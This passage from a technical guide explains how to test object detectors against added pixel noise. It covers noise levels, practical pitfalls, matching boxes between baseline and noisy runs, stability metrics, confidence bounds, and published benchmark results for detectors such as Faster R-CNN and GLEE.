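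Without raw data, the tester can film a motionless scene with fixed exposure and measure how much each pixel in the processed video varies over time. This gives a rough estimate of the noise, which may be too low for moving scenes if the camera reduces noise by averaging successive frames. Footage from the camera already contains this noise, and the variances of independent noise sources add, so adding noise with σ = 0.01 to footage with σ = 0.005 gives a total of about 0.011.

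Another approach is to run a sweep, as in Kitware's workflow, increasing the noise in steps (perhaps doubling σ from 0.0025 up to 0.08) and recording where each detection starts to fail. In the linear model, a detection with margin m has a 10% chance of disappearing when σ = m/(1.28‖w‖). For a pedestrian with a margin of 0.06, that happens at σ = 0.016 if the gradient length ‖w‖ is 3, and at σ = 0.004 if it is 12. The two pedestrians have the same score, but the sweep shows that the second detection is much weaker. A sweep takes more computing time than testing a single level, because each step needs its own noisy copies.

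A sweep also avoids conclusions that depend on an arbitrary choice of levels. Shen and colleagues compared two classifiers that had almost the same accuracy on the benchmark's Gaussian noise and found that one was more robust over the full range of visual change. For another pair, the benchmark and the full range gave opposite rankings. Continuing a sweep after most detections have failed or people can no longer recognise the objects adds little. The useful levels for choosing which detections to review are probably those that change a small percentage of them, since a list of nearly every detection doesn't narrow down what to review.

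### Limits based on human vision

The noise strength can also be based on what people can see, as Hu, Salay and colleagues proposed in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020). In their proposal, a robustness requirement specifies a change to the image, a range of strengths for that change, and how each output should respond. If an object moves sideways, its box should move with it and its class should stay the same. If noise is added, no output should change. The range should include every strength that would not affect a person's perception.

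In the 2020 paper, Hu and her co-authors used a formula called VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio) to estimate whether a change is visible, rather than measuring anyone's perception. They increased the variance of Gaussian noise on a street photograph, and the noise was invisible according to VSNR up to a variance of 0.067. A detector was therefore required to tolerate any variance up to that level on this image. YOLOv4 failed at 0.001, where it mislabelled a sign as a traffic light but also found a car that it had missed in the original.

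The limit of 0.067 is hard to believe. The paper does not give the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, this variance means σ = 0.26, the same as level 4 in the table above, which is easy to see. If they run from 0 to 255, the noise that made YOLOv4 fail had a σ of only 0.03 grey levels, and rounding to whole levels would have erased it. The scale from 0 to 1 is therefore more likely, which suggests that VSNR gave a poor estimate of what people can see. The failure at σ = 0.03, or about 8 grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale, is more informative, although it comes from a single image.

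A follow-up by Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, did test people. About 2,000 participants saw photographs for 0.2 seconds each and decided whether they showed a car. The experiment covered eight kinds of change, including Gaussian noise, with 1,000 pairs of original and changed images for each kind and five answers per image. The researchers sorted the pairs by visual change and used a statistical test to find the level at which people became less accurate than they were on the originals. For Gaussian noise, this was a visual change of 0.91.

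They turned the limit into two requirements. For all noise up to 0.91, a model's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images, and its answers must stay as consistent as they do under the smallest changes. Testers can check the second requirement without labels. None of the 13 classifiers they tested met either requirement with 95% confidence, but the shortfalls under Gaussian noise were small. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, was correct on 99.53% of the originals and 99.08% of the noisy images. The rule is also very strict, because a model must show that it does no worse even after allowing for sampling error. A model whose accuracy was unaffected by noise would pass only about 5% of the time.

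The value 0.91 comes from a yes-or-no question about one object, so it does not transfer directly to a detector that must find a distant pedestrian in a street scene. The limits also varied with the images. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ordinary photographs and 0.61 on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10. Hu and her co-authors say that each combination of task, type of image and type of change needs its own experiment with people.

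People also notice noise at much lower strengths than would stop them recognising a car. A visual change of 0.91 is severe, so it sets an upper limit for a stress test but is little help in choosing a limit for slight noise. For faint Gaussian noise, human performance may even be too easy a standard. When Shen and colleagues compared the classifiers with 7,718 people, every classifier kept its answers more consistently than the people did. This may be partly because no participant saw the same picture twice, so the human figure includes disagreement between different people after a glance of 0.2 seconds. For noise that people cannot see, the 2020 paper's simpler rule that the detections should not change at all makes more sense.

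### Practical errors

Pixel values cannot go below black or above white, so software clips any noise that would take them there. On a black pixel, this removes the negative half of the noise, which raises the average by 0.4σ. At σ = 0.01 the shift is only one grey level, but at σ = 0.08 it is 8 levels, enough to turn the shadows of a night scene visibly grey. Some lost detections may then result from lower contrast rather than from noise. Not clipping is worse, because 8-bit arithmetic can wrap around and turn 250 + 10 into 4, which puts a nearly black dot in a white area.

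Rounding sets a lower limit on the noise strength. imgaug, a library that includes the common corruptions, always returns whole grey levels when it applies them. At σ = 0.001, rounding removes the noise from about 95% of the values, so the test mostly compares the image with itself. Noise weaker than about half a grey level only makes sense if the detector accepts unrounded values.

Noise added before resizing can lose most of its strength. Many detectors shrink their input, for example from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide. If the software averages each block of 3 × 3 pixels, independent noise falls to a third of its strength, so σ = 0.01 becomes 0.0033. Other resizing methods reduce it less. Noise added after resizing reaches the detector at the chosen σ. To imitate a camera, the tester should add the noise before resizing and report its strength both before and after.

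Noise that has the same pattern on every frame acts like dirt on the lens. If the detector misses a pedestrian for 30 frames, that one pattern may be the cause, so the 30 misses do not count as independent evidence. A software setting can cause this repetition. Kornia, an image-processing library, can apply the same transformation to a whole batch of images, and Cornucopia, another library, can add the same noise to all images or all colour channels. Identical noise in the three channels looks grey instead of coloured and changes the brightness more. If brightness is the average of the channels, independent noise changes it only 58% as much.

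A tester who doesn't record the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random values, may be unable to reproduce a lost detection. Deriving a different seed from each frame number gives every frame fresh noise and still allows two detectors to be tested on identical images. The software version is also worth recording, because an update could change the random values that a seed produces. Saving the noisy images is safer. The instructions for the classifier benchmark, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend using its stored JPEG files instead of regenerating the noise, so that everyone tests on the same images. However, JPEG compression alters faint noise, so a lossless format such as PNG is better for a test at σ = 0.01.

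## Comparing the two runs and scoring the changes

For every frame, the detector has produced two lists of boxes, one from the recorded image and one from the noisy copy. Software has to work out which boxes in the two lists belong together before anyone can count changes. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023), which deals with automated driving, calls this object matching. In that paper, a tester compares the system under test with a reference system whose output is the desired result. In a noise test, the baseline run replaces the reference system. The baseline run contains the detector's own errors, so a mismatch only means that the two runs disagree.

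### A matching procedure

The following procedure handles one frame at a time:

1. Calculate the overlap between every baseline box and every noisy-run box.
2. Take the pairs with the same class and an overlap of at least 0.5. Match boxes one to one so that the total overlap is as large as possible.
3. Match the leftover boxes in the same way, but ignore the class. These pairs are reclassified detections.
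4. Count each remaining baseline box as lost and each remaining noisy-run box as added.
5. Return to the pairs from step 2. If the overlap is below 0.75, the detection has moved. Otherwise it is stable.

The limits of 0.5 and 0.75 are choices, and the 0.75 limit is stricter for small objects. A sideways shift of 2 pixels leaves an overlap of 0.90 for a box 40 pixels wide but only 0.67 for a box 10 pixels wide. If a shift reduces the overlap below 0.5, the procedure counts one lost and one added detection.

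Simpler programs repeatedly match the remaining pair with the highest overlap, which can mismatch boxes in crowds. Suppose two people have boxes of the same size, 40 pixels wide, with the second 19 pixels to the right of the first. Noise moves the first box 10 pixels to the left and the second 11. The second person's new box now has an overlap of 0.67 with the first person's old box, higher than either person's overlap with their own old box (0.60 and 0.57). The simple program therefore pairs those two boxes. The other two barely overlap, so it reports one lost and one added detection. Maximising the total overlap correctly gives two moved detections. The Hungarian algorithm, available in standard numerical libraries, finds this best matching quickly.

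Here is one frame with invented scores and a threshold of 0.5:

| Object | Baseline run | Noisy run | Overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the kerb | person, 0.95 | person, 0.55 | 0.93 | stable |
| Pedestrian across the road | person, 0.51 | no box (person, 0.49) | – | lost |
| Bicycle | bicycle, 0.72 | motorcycle, 0.64 | 0.91 | reclassified |
| Parked car | car, 0.88 | car, 0.86 | 0.60 | moved |
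| Litter bin | no box (person, 0.47) | person, 0.52 | – | added |

The first column is only for the reader. On unlabelled footage, the software has only the boxes, classes and scores, which don't show that one "person" is a litter bin.

### How the threshold misleads

The pedestrian at the kerb counts as stable although her score fell by 0.40, while the pedestrian across the road counts as lost after a fall of 0.02. The two changes differ even more in the raw value z, which many detectors calculate and convert to a score s with the logistic function, so z = ln(s/(1 − s)). For the pedestrian at the kerb, z drops from 2.94 to 0.20, while for the other pedestrian it drops from 0.04 to −0.04, about one thirty-fourth as much.

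One remedy is to save every box that scores above a very low threshold, such as 0.05, and record how each score changes. The extra boxes do not affect the higher-scoring ones, because in ordinary non-maximum suppression a box cannot delete another with a higher score. The tester can later apply any higher threshold without running the detector again.

Recording scores also provides more information than counting losses. Suppose a detection's scores over 20 noisy copies have a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The threshold of 0.50 is 2 standard deviations below the mean, so the linear model gives a 2.3% chance of a loss per copy, even though 20 copies would more often than not show no losses. The estimate only works when scores change gradually. If non-maximum suppression deletes a box as a duplicate, there is no score to record, so the tester should count these cases separately.

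Another remedy is to use a lower threshold for the noisy run, for example 0.5 for the baseline and 0.4 for the noisy copy. The pedestrian across the road then keeps her match at 0.49, and only larger drops count as losses. A box counts as added only if it scores at least 0.5 in the noisy run and no matching baseline box scores above 0.4, which excludes the litter bin. This shortens the reviewer's list, but it understates the effect of noise in use, where the detector has one threshold and would miss the pedestrian at 0.49. The method also still misses the fall from 0.95 to 0.55.

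Reporting the results at several thresholds shows both cases. In the invented frame, the detector loses no detections at 0.3. At 0.5 it loses the pedestrian across the road, and at 0.7 it loses the bicycle and the pedestrian at the kerb.

### A control run without noise

Some detectors give slightly different results when they process the same image twice. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. The software may also use a different calculation method from one run to the next, or process the image in a different batch. These differences are usually tiny, but they can remove a box that scores just above the cutoff, such as 0.5001 when the cutoff is 0.5.

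A control run reveals this. The tester processes the recorded images again with σ = 0 and compares the result with the baseline run. The control images should go through every step that the noisy images do, including saving and reloading, so that the comparison also catches mistakes in the software. For example, NRTK's *Demonstrating Affine Transformations* mentions that its YOLO detector expects colours in the order blue, green, red, while the plotting library expects red, green, blue, so the two are easy to mix up. If only the noisy run mixed up the colours, the tester would wrongly attribute the resulting changes to the noise.

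The NRTK notebook includes a check of this kind, which applies a shift, a rotation and a crop, each set to leave the image unchanged, and confirms that the detections match the baseline perfectly. The check uses a single image and compares average precision, which can stay at 1.0 when scores change slightly. A control run that compares the scores themselves over all the footage is more sensitive.

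If the control run loses 0.3% of detections and the noisy run loses 1.5%, the noise accounts for roughly 1.2 percentage points. If the noisy run loses only 0.4%, the test has shown almost no effect from the noise, and the tester should fix the software before increasing the noise.

### Measures that need no labels

The most direct measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = (lost + reclassified) / baseline detections

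In the invented frame, the flip rate is (1 + 1)/4 = 50%. Counting the moved car as a flip would raise it to 75%, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without its definition. Added detections need a separate rate, which here is 1/4 = 25%.

A low flip rate is not evidence of accuracy. A detector that returned the same box for every image would have a flip rate of zero, and the calculation leaves out any pedestrian a detector misses in both runs.

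Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, describe a form of documentation for AI models that they developed at IBM. Their example covers a detector trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. It uses three measures to compare the detector's output on 100 original images and their corrupted copies:

- Detection stability is the share of images for which the number of boxes stays the same.
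- Set stability is the number of class labels that appear in both outputs, divided by the number that appear in either.
- Bounding box stability is the area inside boxes in both outputs, divided by the area inside boxes in either.

In the FactSheet's example, the detector finds a person and a teddy bear in the original image, and a person and a dog in the corrupted one. Both outputs have two boxes, so detection stability is 1. Set stability is 1/3 because the outputs share one of three distinct labels. Bounding box stability is 0.94.

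Detection stability compares only the total number of boxes, so a missed object and a false detection can cancel out. The invented frame has four boxes in each run and scores a perfect 1, even though the second run misses a pedestrian and labels a litter bin as a person. Set stability for that frame is 2/4 because the bicycle's label changed to "motorcycle". Without that change it would also be 1, since "person" still appears in both lists.

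Bounding box stability gives large objects most of the weight. If a frame contains a car of 400 × 300 pixels and a separate, distant pedestrian of 10 × 25, losing the pedestrian only reduces the measure to 0.998. Detection stability can make crowded scenes look unstable even when the individual detections are fairly secure. If an image has 30 boxes that each have an independent 1% chance of disappearing, there is a 26% chance of losing at least one.

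For deliberate attacks, Richards and colleagues change the rules to count only losses. An image passes the first test if the attacked copy has at least as many boxes as the original, and the second if every original label is still present. The first test can still miss a lost box if the attacked copy also has a false one. One-to-one matching avoids this because it compares each box separately.

NRTK takes a different approach, which it calls relative mAP (mean average precision). It treats the baseline detections as if they were correct labels and calculates the AP of the altered run against them. A value of 1 therefore means agreement with the baseline, not accuracy. This is convenient because existing AP software can do the work, but AP has some odd effects when testers use it this way:

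- AP depends on the order of the scores, not their size. If every score falls by the same amount and all the boxes stay above the threshold, relative mAP doesn't change.
- An added box costs nothing if it scores lower than every matched box of its class.
- Each class has the same weight. In NRTK's example image, the detector finds 15 cars, 5 people, 2 trucks and 1 motorcycle. Losing the motorcycle would lower relative mAP by 0.25, while losing one car would lower it by only about 0.02.

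### Measures that need labels

With labelled images, a tester can measure how noise affects accuracy. The benchmark by Michaelis and colleagues summarises this as mean performance under corruption (mPC):

mPC = (1 / (N_c N_s)) Σ_c Σ_s P(c, s)

P(c, s) is the detector's AP on images with corruption c at severity level s. With N_c = 15 corruptions and N_s = 5 levels, mPC is the average of 75 AP values. Dividing it by the AP on clean images gives relative performance under corruption (rPC):

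rPC = mPC / P_clean

The benchmark ranks detectors by mPC and reports the other figures to show whether a high mPC comes from better performance on clean images or better resistance to corruption. Suppose one detector has an AP of 40 on clean images and an mPC of 20, and another has a clean AP of 30 and an mPC of 18. The second has the higher rPC (60% against 50%), but the first is more accurate on corrupted images.

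rPC can also improve when the loss stays the same. If a better network raises the first detector's clean AP to 45 and its mPC to 25, it still loses 20 points, but its rPC rises from 50% to 56%. Michaelis and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they gave one detector more powerful networks for extracting image features. Except under blur, clean and corrupted performance rose by about the same number of points.

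The main weakness of mPC for a noise test is that only 3 of its 15 corruptions are noise. A detector that handles noise badly can still get a good average if it handles fog and blur well, so testers should report the AP for each kind and level of noise separately. Values from different datasets are also not directly comparable, because the definition of P varies. For the Pascal VOC images, a box needs an overlap of 0.5 to count as correct, while for COCO and the Cityscapes street scenes the benchmark averages over stricter limits up to 0.95.

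AP also hides changes that cancel out. If noise makes the detector miss 30 pedestrians it had found and find 30 it had missed, recall stays the same. A tester who has labels can use them with the matching procedure to report four numbers: correct detections lost, false detections lost, correct detections added and false detections added.

A measure introduced in *Putting image manipulations in context* concentrates on one labelled person and asks how many false positives the user would have to accept to keep detecting her. If her box scores s, the threshold can be no higher than s, and the required false-positive rate is

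FP(s) = false positives scoring at least s / number of images

Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.56 on the clean image and 0.12 on the noisy one. A threshold of 0.56 produces 0.02 false positives per image, while a threshold of 0.12 would produce 3, so detecting the pedestrian in the noisy image would mean accepting 150 times as many false positives. This ratio is more informative than the 0.44 drop in score, because the same drop might be harmless for a detector that gives few false objects a score above 0.12.

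The measure is undefined if the detector proposes no box for the person. It is also imprecise at high scores, where false positives are rare. A rate based on two false positives in 10,000 images could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

### How many noisy copies to run

Testing only one noisy copy of each image leaves most weak detections unidentified. If noise removes a detection with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one loss in n copies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10%, this chance is 10% with one copy and 88% with 20.

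If no copy shows a loss, p may still be above zero. The highest value compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, this gives an upper bound of 13.9%, so a detection that survives 20 noisy copies could still disappear about one time in seven. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 copies without a loss. The fraction 3/n approximates the bound well, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses it to show how many runs very low limits require. Confirming a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure.

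When some copies show a loss, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few losses. One loss in 20 copies gives a bound of 21.6%, and one loss in 473 copies gives a bound of 1%. The bound is exact if the copies are independent draws from the same distribution, a condition that *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) also states. Using fresh noise for each copy satisfies this condition. The result applies only to that detection in that frame, at the chosen kind and level of noise.

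The more familiar "plus or minus" formula is unreliable for rare losses. If there are none, it gives a margin of error of zero. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, a testing framework for image and text classifiers, give a condition for using the normal approximation behind it:

N > 9 × max((1 − r)/r, r/(1 − r))

Here r is the probability of a correct answer and N is the number of samples. For r = 0.99, N has to be more than 891.

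TestifAI saves computing time by stopping a test once its estimate has settled. This is reasonable for a rough estimate, but it can invalidate a confidence bound. For example, a tester might plan 299 copies, see a loss, extend the run to 473 and keep extending it until the bound falls below 1%. Each extension gives the detector another chance to pass by luck, so the overall confidence is below 95%.

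Making 299 noisy copies of each of the 108,000 frames in an hour of video produces about 32 million images. At 100 images a second, the detector would need 90 hours to process them. A faster plan is to run perhaps 20 copies of each frame, then several hundred more copies of each frame where something changed.

The tester should then estimate the loss rate from the new copies alone, because chance helped to select the frames. Suppose 1,000 detections all have a true loss rate of 5%. In 20 copies, about 75 will disappear three times or more, giving an estimated loss rate of at least 15%. With new copies, most of these estimates will fall back towards 5%.

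### Why video frames do not count separately

The calculations above concern noisy copies of one image. Estimating a flip rate for a whole collection of footage raises another problem, because neighbouring video frames are almost the same picture. At 30 frames per second, a pedestrian in view for two seconds appears in 60 frames. If she is dim and half hidden in one frame, she probably is in the next one too, so her margin is probably small in both, even if the noise is independent in every frame.

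Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of detections per scene and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same scene. Suppose a tester has 100 scenes with 300 detections each and finds a flip rate of 2%. If all 30,000 detections were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 0.16 percentage points. With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 61, so the detections contain about as much information as 490 independent ones, and the margin is 1.2 percentage points.

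The tester doesn't usually know ρ. Resampling by scene, a form of the bootstrap, avoids having to estimate it:

1. Divide the footage into scenes so that the same pedestrian or parked car never appears in two of them.
2. From the 100 scenes, draw 100 at random with replacement. Some scenes will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate the flip rate over all the detections in the drawn scenes.
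4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

"Scene" here means a continuous stretch of footage. *Automated Identification of Training Data Candidates for Perception Systems* uses the word for a single sensor sample, such as one video frame, and resampling those would bring back the original problem. If several scenes come from the same drive, with the same weather and camera settings, resampling whole drives may be safer. With only a handful of scenes or drives, no resampling method gives a trustworthy interval.

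To compare two detectors, the tester should draw the same scenes for both and calculate the difference in flip rate each time. Difficult scenes then affect both detectors, so much of their influence cancels out.

The number of scenes also limits what a result with no losses can show. If 30,000 detections from 100 scenes all survive the noise, the simple formula gives an upper bound of 0.01% on the loss rate. But the test covered only 100 scenes, so at 95% confidence up to 3% of similar scenes could still contain a loss.

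### Estimating the probability of failure

Researchers who study image classifiers call the chance of keeping the right answer under random disturbance probabilistic robustness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for an image x with the correct label y as

PR(x, γ) = P(f(x + δ) = y)

where f is the classifier and δ is a random disturbance within a radius γ. For a detector, the equivalent is the probability that a correct detection still has a match of the same class in a noisy copy. Tests against attacks ask instead whether any disturbance within the radius causes an error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places probabilistic robustness between average performance and this worst case, since it tolerates errors for a small share of disturbances.

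*PRBench* uses two measures for a whole dataset, the average PR over all images and ProbAcc(ρ), which is the share of images with a PR of at least 1 − ρ. ProbAcc(ρ) is useful because an average failure rate of 2% could mean that every image fails 2% of the time or that 2% of images always fail.

Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10, using uniform noise of radius 0.03. Average PR was 97.6%, but the failures were concentrated in a minority of images. Only 89.8% of images kept the right label in at least 99% of their noisy copies, and about 5% of images lost it in more than a tenth of their copies. Strong attacks within the same radius fooled the classifier on every image.

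Both measures include only images that the classifier gets right without noise. Zhang and colleagues report that the code from an earlier study appeared to include misclassified images too, so an image could count as robust because the classifier kept giving the same wrong answer. They corrected this in their own experiments. With unlabelled footage, a tester needs a reviewer to make this correction. Otherwise, a litter bin that the detector labels "person" in every noisy copy gets a perfect score.

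For rare failures, plain sampling takes too many copies. Zhang and colleagues credit Webb and others (2019) with an early estimator for such cases that needs only the model's outputs. It uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. Suppose a pedestrian scores 0.93 and the threshold is 0.5. The tester first finds a score that 10% of the noisy copies fall below. The method then uses those copies to generate new ones that also stay below that score, and finds the next level, which 10% of the new copies fall below. If it takes six steps to reach 0.5, the chance of a loss is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 copies per step, this takes several thousand detector runs instead of millions. The method relies on scores that fall gradually, so it would work poorly when non-maximum suppression suddenly deletes a box.

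Another option is importance sampling, in which the tester draws noise from a distribution that makes failures common, then weights each result to correct for the change. In the linear model, the best direction to shift the noise is the one that lowers the score fastest. A detection with a margin of 5 standard deviations is lost in about one in 3.5 million ordinary copies. If the tester shifts the noise so that half of the copies lose the detection, 1,000 copies are enough to estimate the original probability with a standard error of about 8% of its value.

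This requires the gradient of the score, which the tester may not have for a commercial detector. If the detector also has a second weakness in a different direction, as the classifier did with the panda photograph tested by Ford and colleagues, few of the shifted copies will reach it, and the estimate will probably be too low, making the detector seem safer than it is. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), which concerns control systems, combines importance sampling with an ongoing search for failure regions.

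Mathematical proof can reduce the number of samples further. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, if a proof rules out failure for all but a share w of the possible inputs, only that share needs sampling, so the number of runs falls by a factor of 1/w. If a proof covered 99% of the possible noise, one hundredth as many copies would be enough. Such proofs are difficult to obtain for neural networks. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that exact methods may not finish in a reasonable time, or may return limits too cautious to be useful. It therefore uses samples to tighten the calculated limits, so its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

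The same paper compares its approach with randomized smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an input and bases its guarantee on how the outputs are distributed. The guarantee covers designed disturbances up to a certain size. It applies to the smoothed model, which combines the answers from the noisy copies, but not to a detector that processes each frame once, even if that detector passes a noise test with the same σ.

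A failure probability also depends on the noise distribution. At a radius of 0.08, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in *PRBench* had an average probabilistic robustness of 76% under uniform noise and 62% under Gaussian noise. Calling a detection "99% robust" therefore means little without the type and strength of the noise.

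## How much current detectors lose under noise

If noise lowers a detector's AP from 40 to 35 on a scale of 100, the tester can judge whether that is a lot by comparing it with published benchmarks. However, most benchmark figures are averages over many kinds of image damage, and the noise in them is much stronger than σ = 0.01.

### The 2019 results

Three of the more recent studies below take their corruptions from the benchmark that Michaelis and colleagues introduced in 2019. They tested detectors trained only on uncorrupted images, applying 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to the test images of Pascal VOC, COCO and Cityscapes.

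One detector, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone (the part of the network that turns pixels into features), ran on all three datasets. Averaged over all corruptions and levels, its AP fell from 80.5 to 48.6 on Pascal VOC (60% of its clean score), from 36.3 to 18.2 on COCO (50%) and from 36.4 to 12.2 on Cityscapes (33%). Michaelis and his co-authors note that Cityscapes contains many small objects, which may explain the larger loss. Pascal VOC uses a more lenient accuracy measure, so comparing COCO with Cityscapes is fairer.

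The COCO result also appears in MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking*, a page from the manual of a popular detection toolbox. The 18.2 is an average over 15 corruptions, only 3 of which are noise, so the detector's score under noise can't be worked out from it. The average would be 18.2 if the detector scored 10 under noise and 20.25 under everything else, or 25 under noise and 16.5 under everything else.

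Testers can produce the missing figure themselves with MMDetection's test script, which has one option that limits the run to the noise corruptions and another that selects the severity levels, including the mildest.

The size of a pixel change is a poor guide to its effect on a detector when the kinds of change differ. Michaelis and colleagues report that impulse noise has a drastic effect even though it changes only a few pixels. Fog and brightness change the whole image but do less harm, because they leave local structure intact. Across the 15 corruptions, larger pixel changes went with slightly smaller losses (a correlation of 0.45 between the size of the change and the share of AP kept).

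The choice of backbone and head also affected the results on COCO:

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 57% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 50% |
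| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 65% |

A stronger backbone raised Faster R-CNN's scores on clean and corrupted images about equally, including under noise, so the loss stayed at about 18 points. A better head helped less. With the same backbone, Cascade R-CNN scored 4.1 points more than Faster R-CNN on clean images but only 1.9 points more on corrupted ones. Hybrid Task Cascade kept the largest share of its clean score and also lost about 18 points. It combines a stronger backbone, a better head and extra training data, so its result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

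Changing the training data made a clearer difference. The same team repainted each training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces the textures but leaves the shapes largely recognisable. They trained Faster R-CNN on both the original and repainted images. On Cityscapes, its clean AP was almost unchanged at 36.3, while its corrupted AP rose from 12.2 to 17.2. So two detectors with nearly the same clean AP can differ considerably on corrupted images.

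### Results for noise alone

*WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2025) gives separate results for each kind of noise. It tests detectors on two datasets of thermal infrared images, which record heat instead of visible light. LLVIP has 3,463 test images from surveillance cameras, with boxes around pedestrians. FLIR has 1,013 test images from a camera on the front of a car, with boxes around people, cars, bicycles and dogs.

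The team used the strongest noise level, 5, for LLVIP but only level 2 for FLIR, whose images are already compressed and become completely degraded at level 5. With the usual settings, level 5 is Gaussian noise with σ = 0.38, and level 2 has σ = 0.12.

The table compares three versions of Faster R-CNN. The first was trained only on COCO's colour photographs. The second was also fine-tuned, or trained further, on infrared images. Each weight in the third is the average of the corresponding weights in the other two. The scores are AP at an overlap of 0.5, and the percentages show how much of its clean-image score each version kept under noise.

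| Test images | COCO only | Fine-tuned | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVIP, clean | 71.2 | 93.7 | 96.1 |
| LLVIP, Gaussian (level 5) | 59.2 (83%) | 67.5 (72%) | 86.7 (90%) |
| LLVIP, shot (level 5) | 51.5 (72%) | 64.8 (69%) | 85.3 (89%) |
| LLVIP, impulse (level 5) | 56.6 (80%) | 71.3 (76%) | 88.5 (92%) |
| FLIR, clean | 65.5 | 77.6 | 82.2 |
| FLIR, Gaussian (level 2) | 31.2 (48%) | 28.1 (36%) | 42.5 (52%) |
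| FLIR, shot (level 2) | 25.3 (39%) | 15.7 (20%) | 30.5 (37%) |
| FLIR, impulse (level 2) | 17.7 (27%) | 13.2 (17%) | 22.5 (27%) |

The noise harmed detection more on FLIR than on LLVIP, even though it was only about a third as strong on FLIR. Medeiros and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the original FLIR images. Resolution may also contribute. FLIR images are 640 × 512 pixels and LLVIP images 1280 × 1024, so an object that fills the same fraction of the image covers a quarter as many pixels in FLIR, and the noise averages out less. A figure such as "72% of clean AP under Gaussian noise" is therefore a useful reference only for similar footage.

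Fine-tuning on FLIR raised AP on clean images by 12 points, but the fine-tuned detector did worse than the original under all three kinds of noise. Testing only on clean images would have missed this loss. The mixture did better than the fine-tuned version on both clean and noisy images and takes no more computing time to run.

The fine-tuned detector's results also vary much more under noise. On LLVIP, the paper reports a score of 93.7 ± 0.9 on clean images and 67.5 ± 7.5 under Gaussian noise. These ranges probably show the spread between training runs. If so, a five-point difference between two detectors under strong noise could easily be due to chance in training. Repeating the noise test on the same trained detector would not reveal this variation.

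### Newer detectors

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared four more recent detectors: YOLOv9-m, YOLOv10-m, YOLOv11-m and RT-DETR-l. The YOLO models are successive versions of a family of fast detectors, while RT-DETR is a transformer. All four had been trained on COCO and received 640-pixel images. The researchers applied one kind of corruption to each of COCO's 5,000 validation images and raised its level from 1 to 5.

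AP declined similarly for all four detectors, with no clear advantage for the later YOLO versions or the transformer. But the test mixed noise with blur, weather and other corruptions, so it could hide a difference that appears only under noise. The three YOLO versions also all date from 2024, which makes this a weak test of long-term progress.

*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested six families of open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects the user names in text. The paper uses "noise" broadly. Its main tests cover pixelation (shrinking the image and enlarging it again, which removes fine detail), motion blur and air turbulence, but not pixel noise.

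The study is still useful for comparing designs, because some of its models differ in only a few respects. GLEE, for example, comes in three versions with different backbones but the same overall design and training stages. On COCO, after the second of those stages, they scored:

| Version | Backbone | Clean AP | Pixelated AP | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLEE-Lite | ResNet-50 | 55.0 | 28.4 | 27 | 52% |
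| GLEE-Plus | Swin-L | 60.4 | 41.9 | 19 | 69% |
| GLEE-Pro | EVA-02-L | 62.0 | 52.8 | 9 | 85% |

The versions with stronger backbones kept a larger share and also lost fewer points, unlike the Faster R-CNN models of 2019. Swin-L and EVA-02-L are both transformers and much larger than ResNet-50, so the comparison does not separate the effects of size and architecture. The ranking also depends on the kind of damage. Under turbulence, GLEE-Plus kept 54% and GLEE-Pro 52%.

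More training helped GLEE-Plus less on pixelated images than on clean ones. Between its first and second training stages, its score rose from 44.0 to 60.4 on clean images but only from 36.2 to 41.9 on pixelated ones, so the share of its clean score that it kept fell from 82% to 69%. The second stage included COCO images, which probably explains much of the clean gain. YOLO-World, a convolutional family, lost 32 points in its smallest version and 35 in its largest, although the share it kept rose from 14% to 27%.

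Some newer detectors lose less, at least under pixelation, while others only start from a higher score. For pixel noise, these studies include no figures comparing old and new detectors under the same conditions, so a more recent model may not handle noise better.

### Architecture, training and object size

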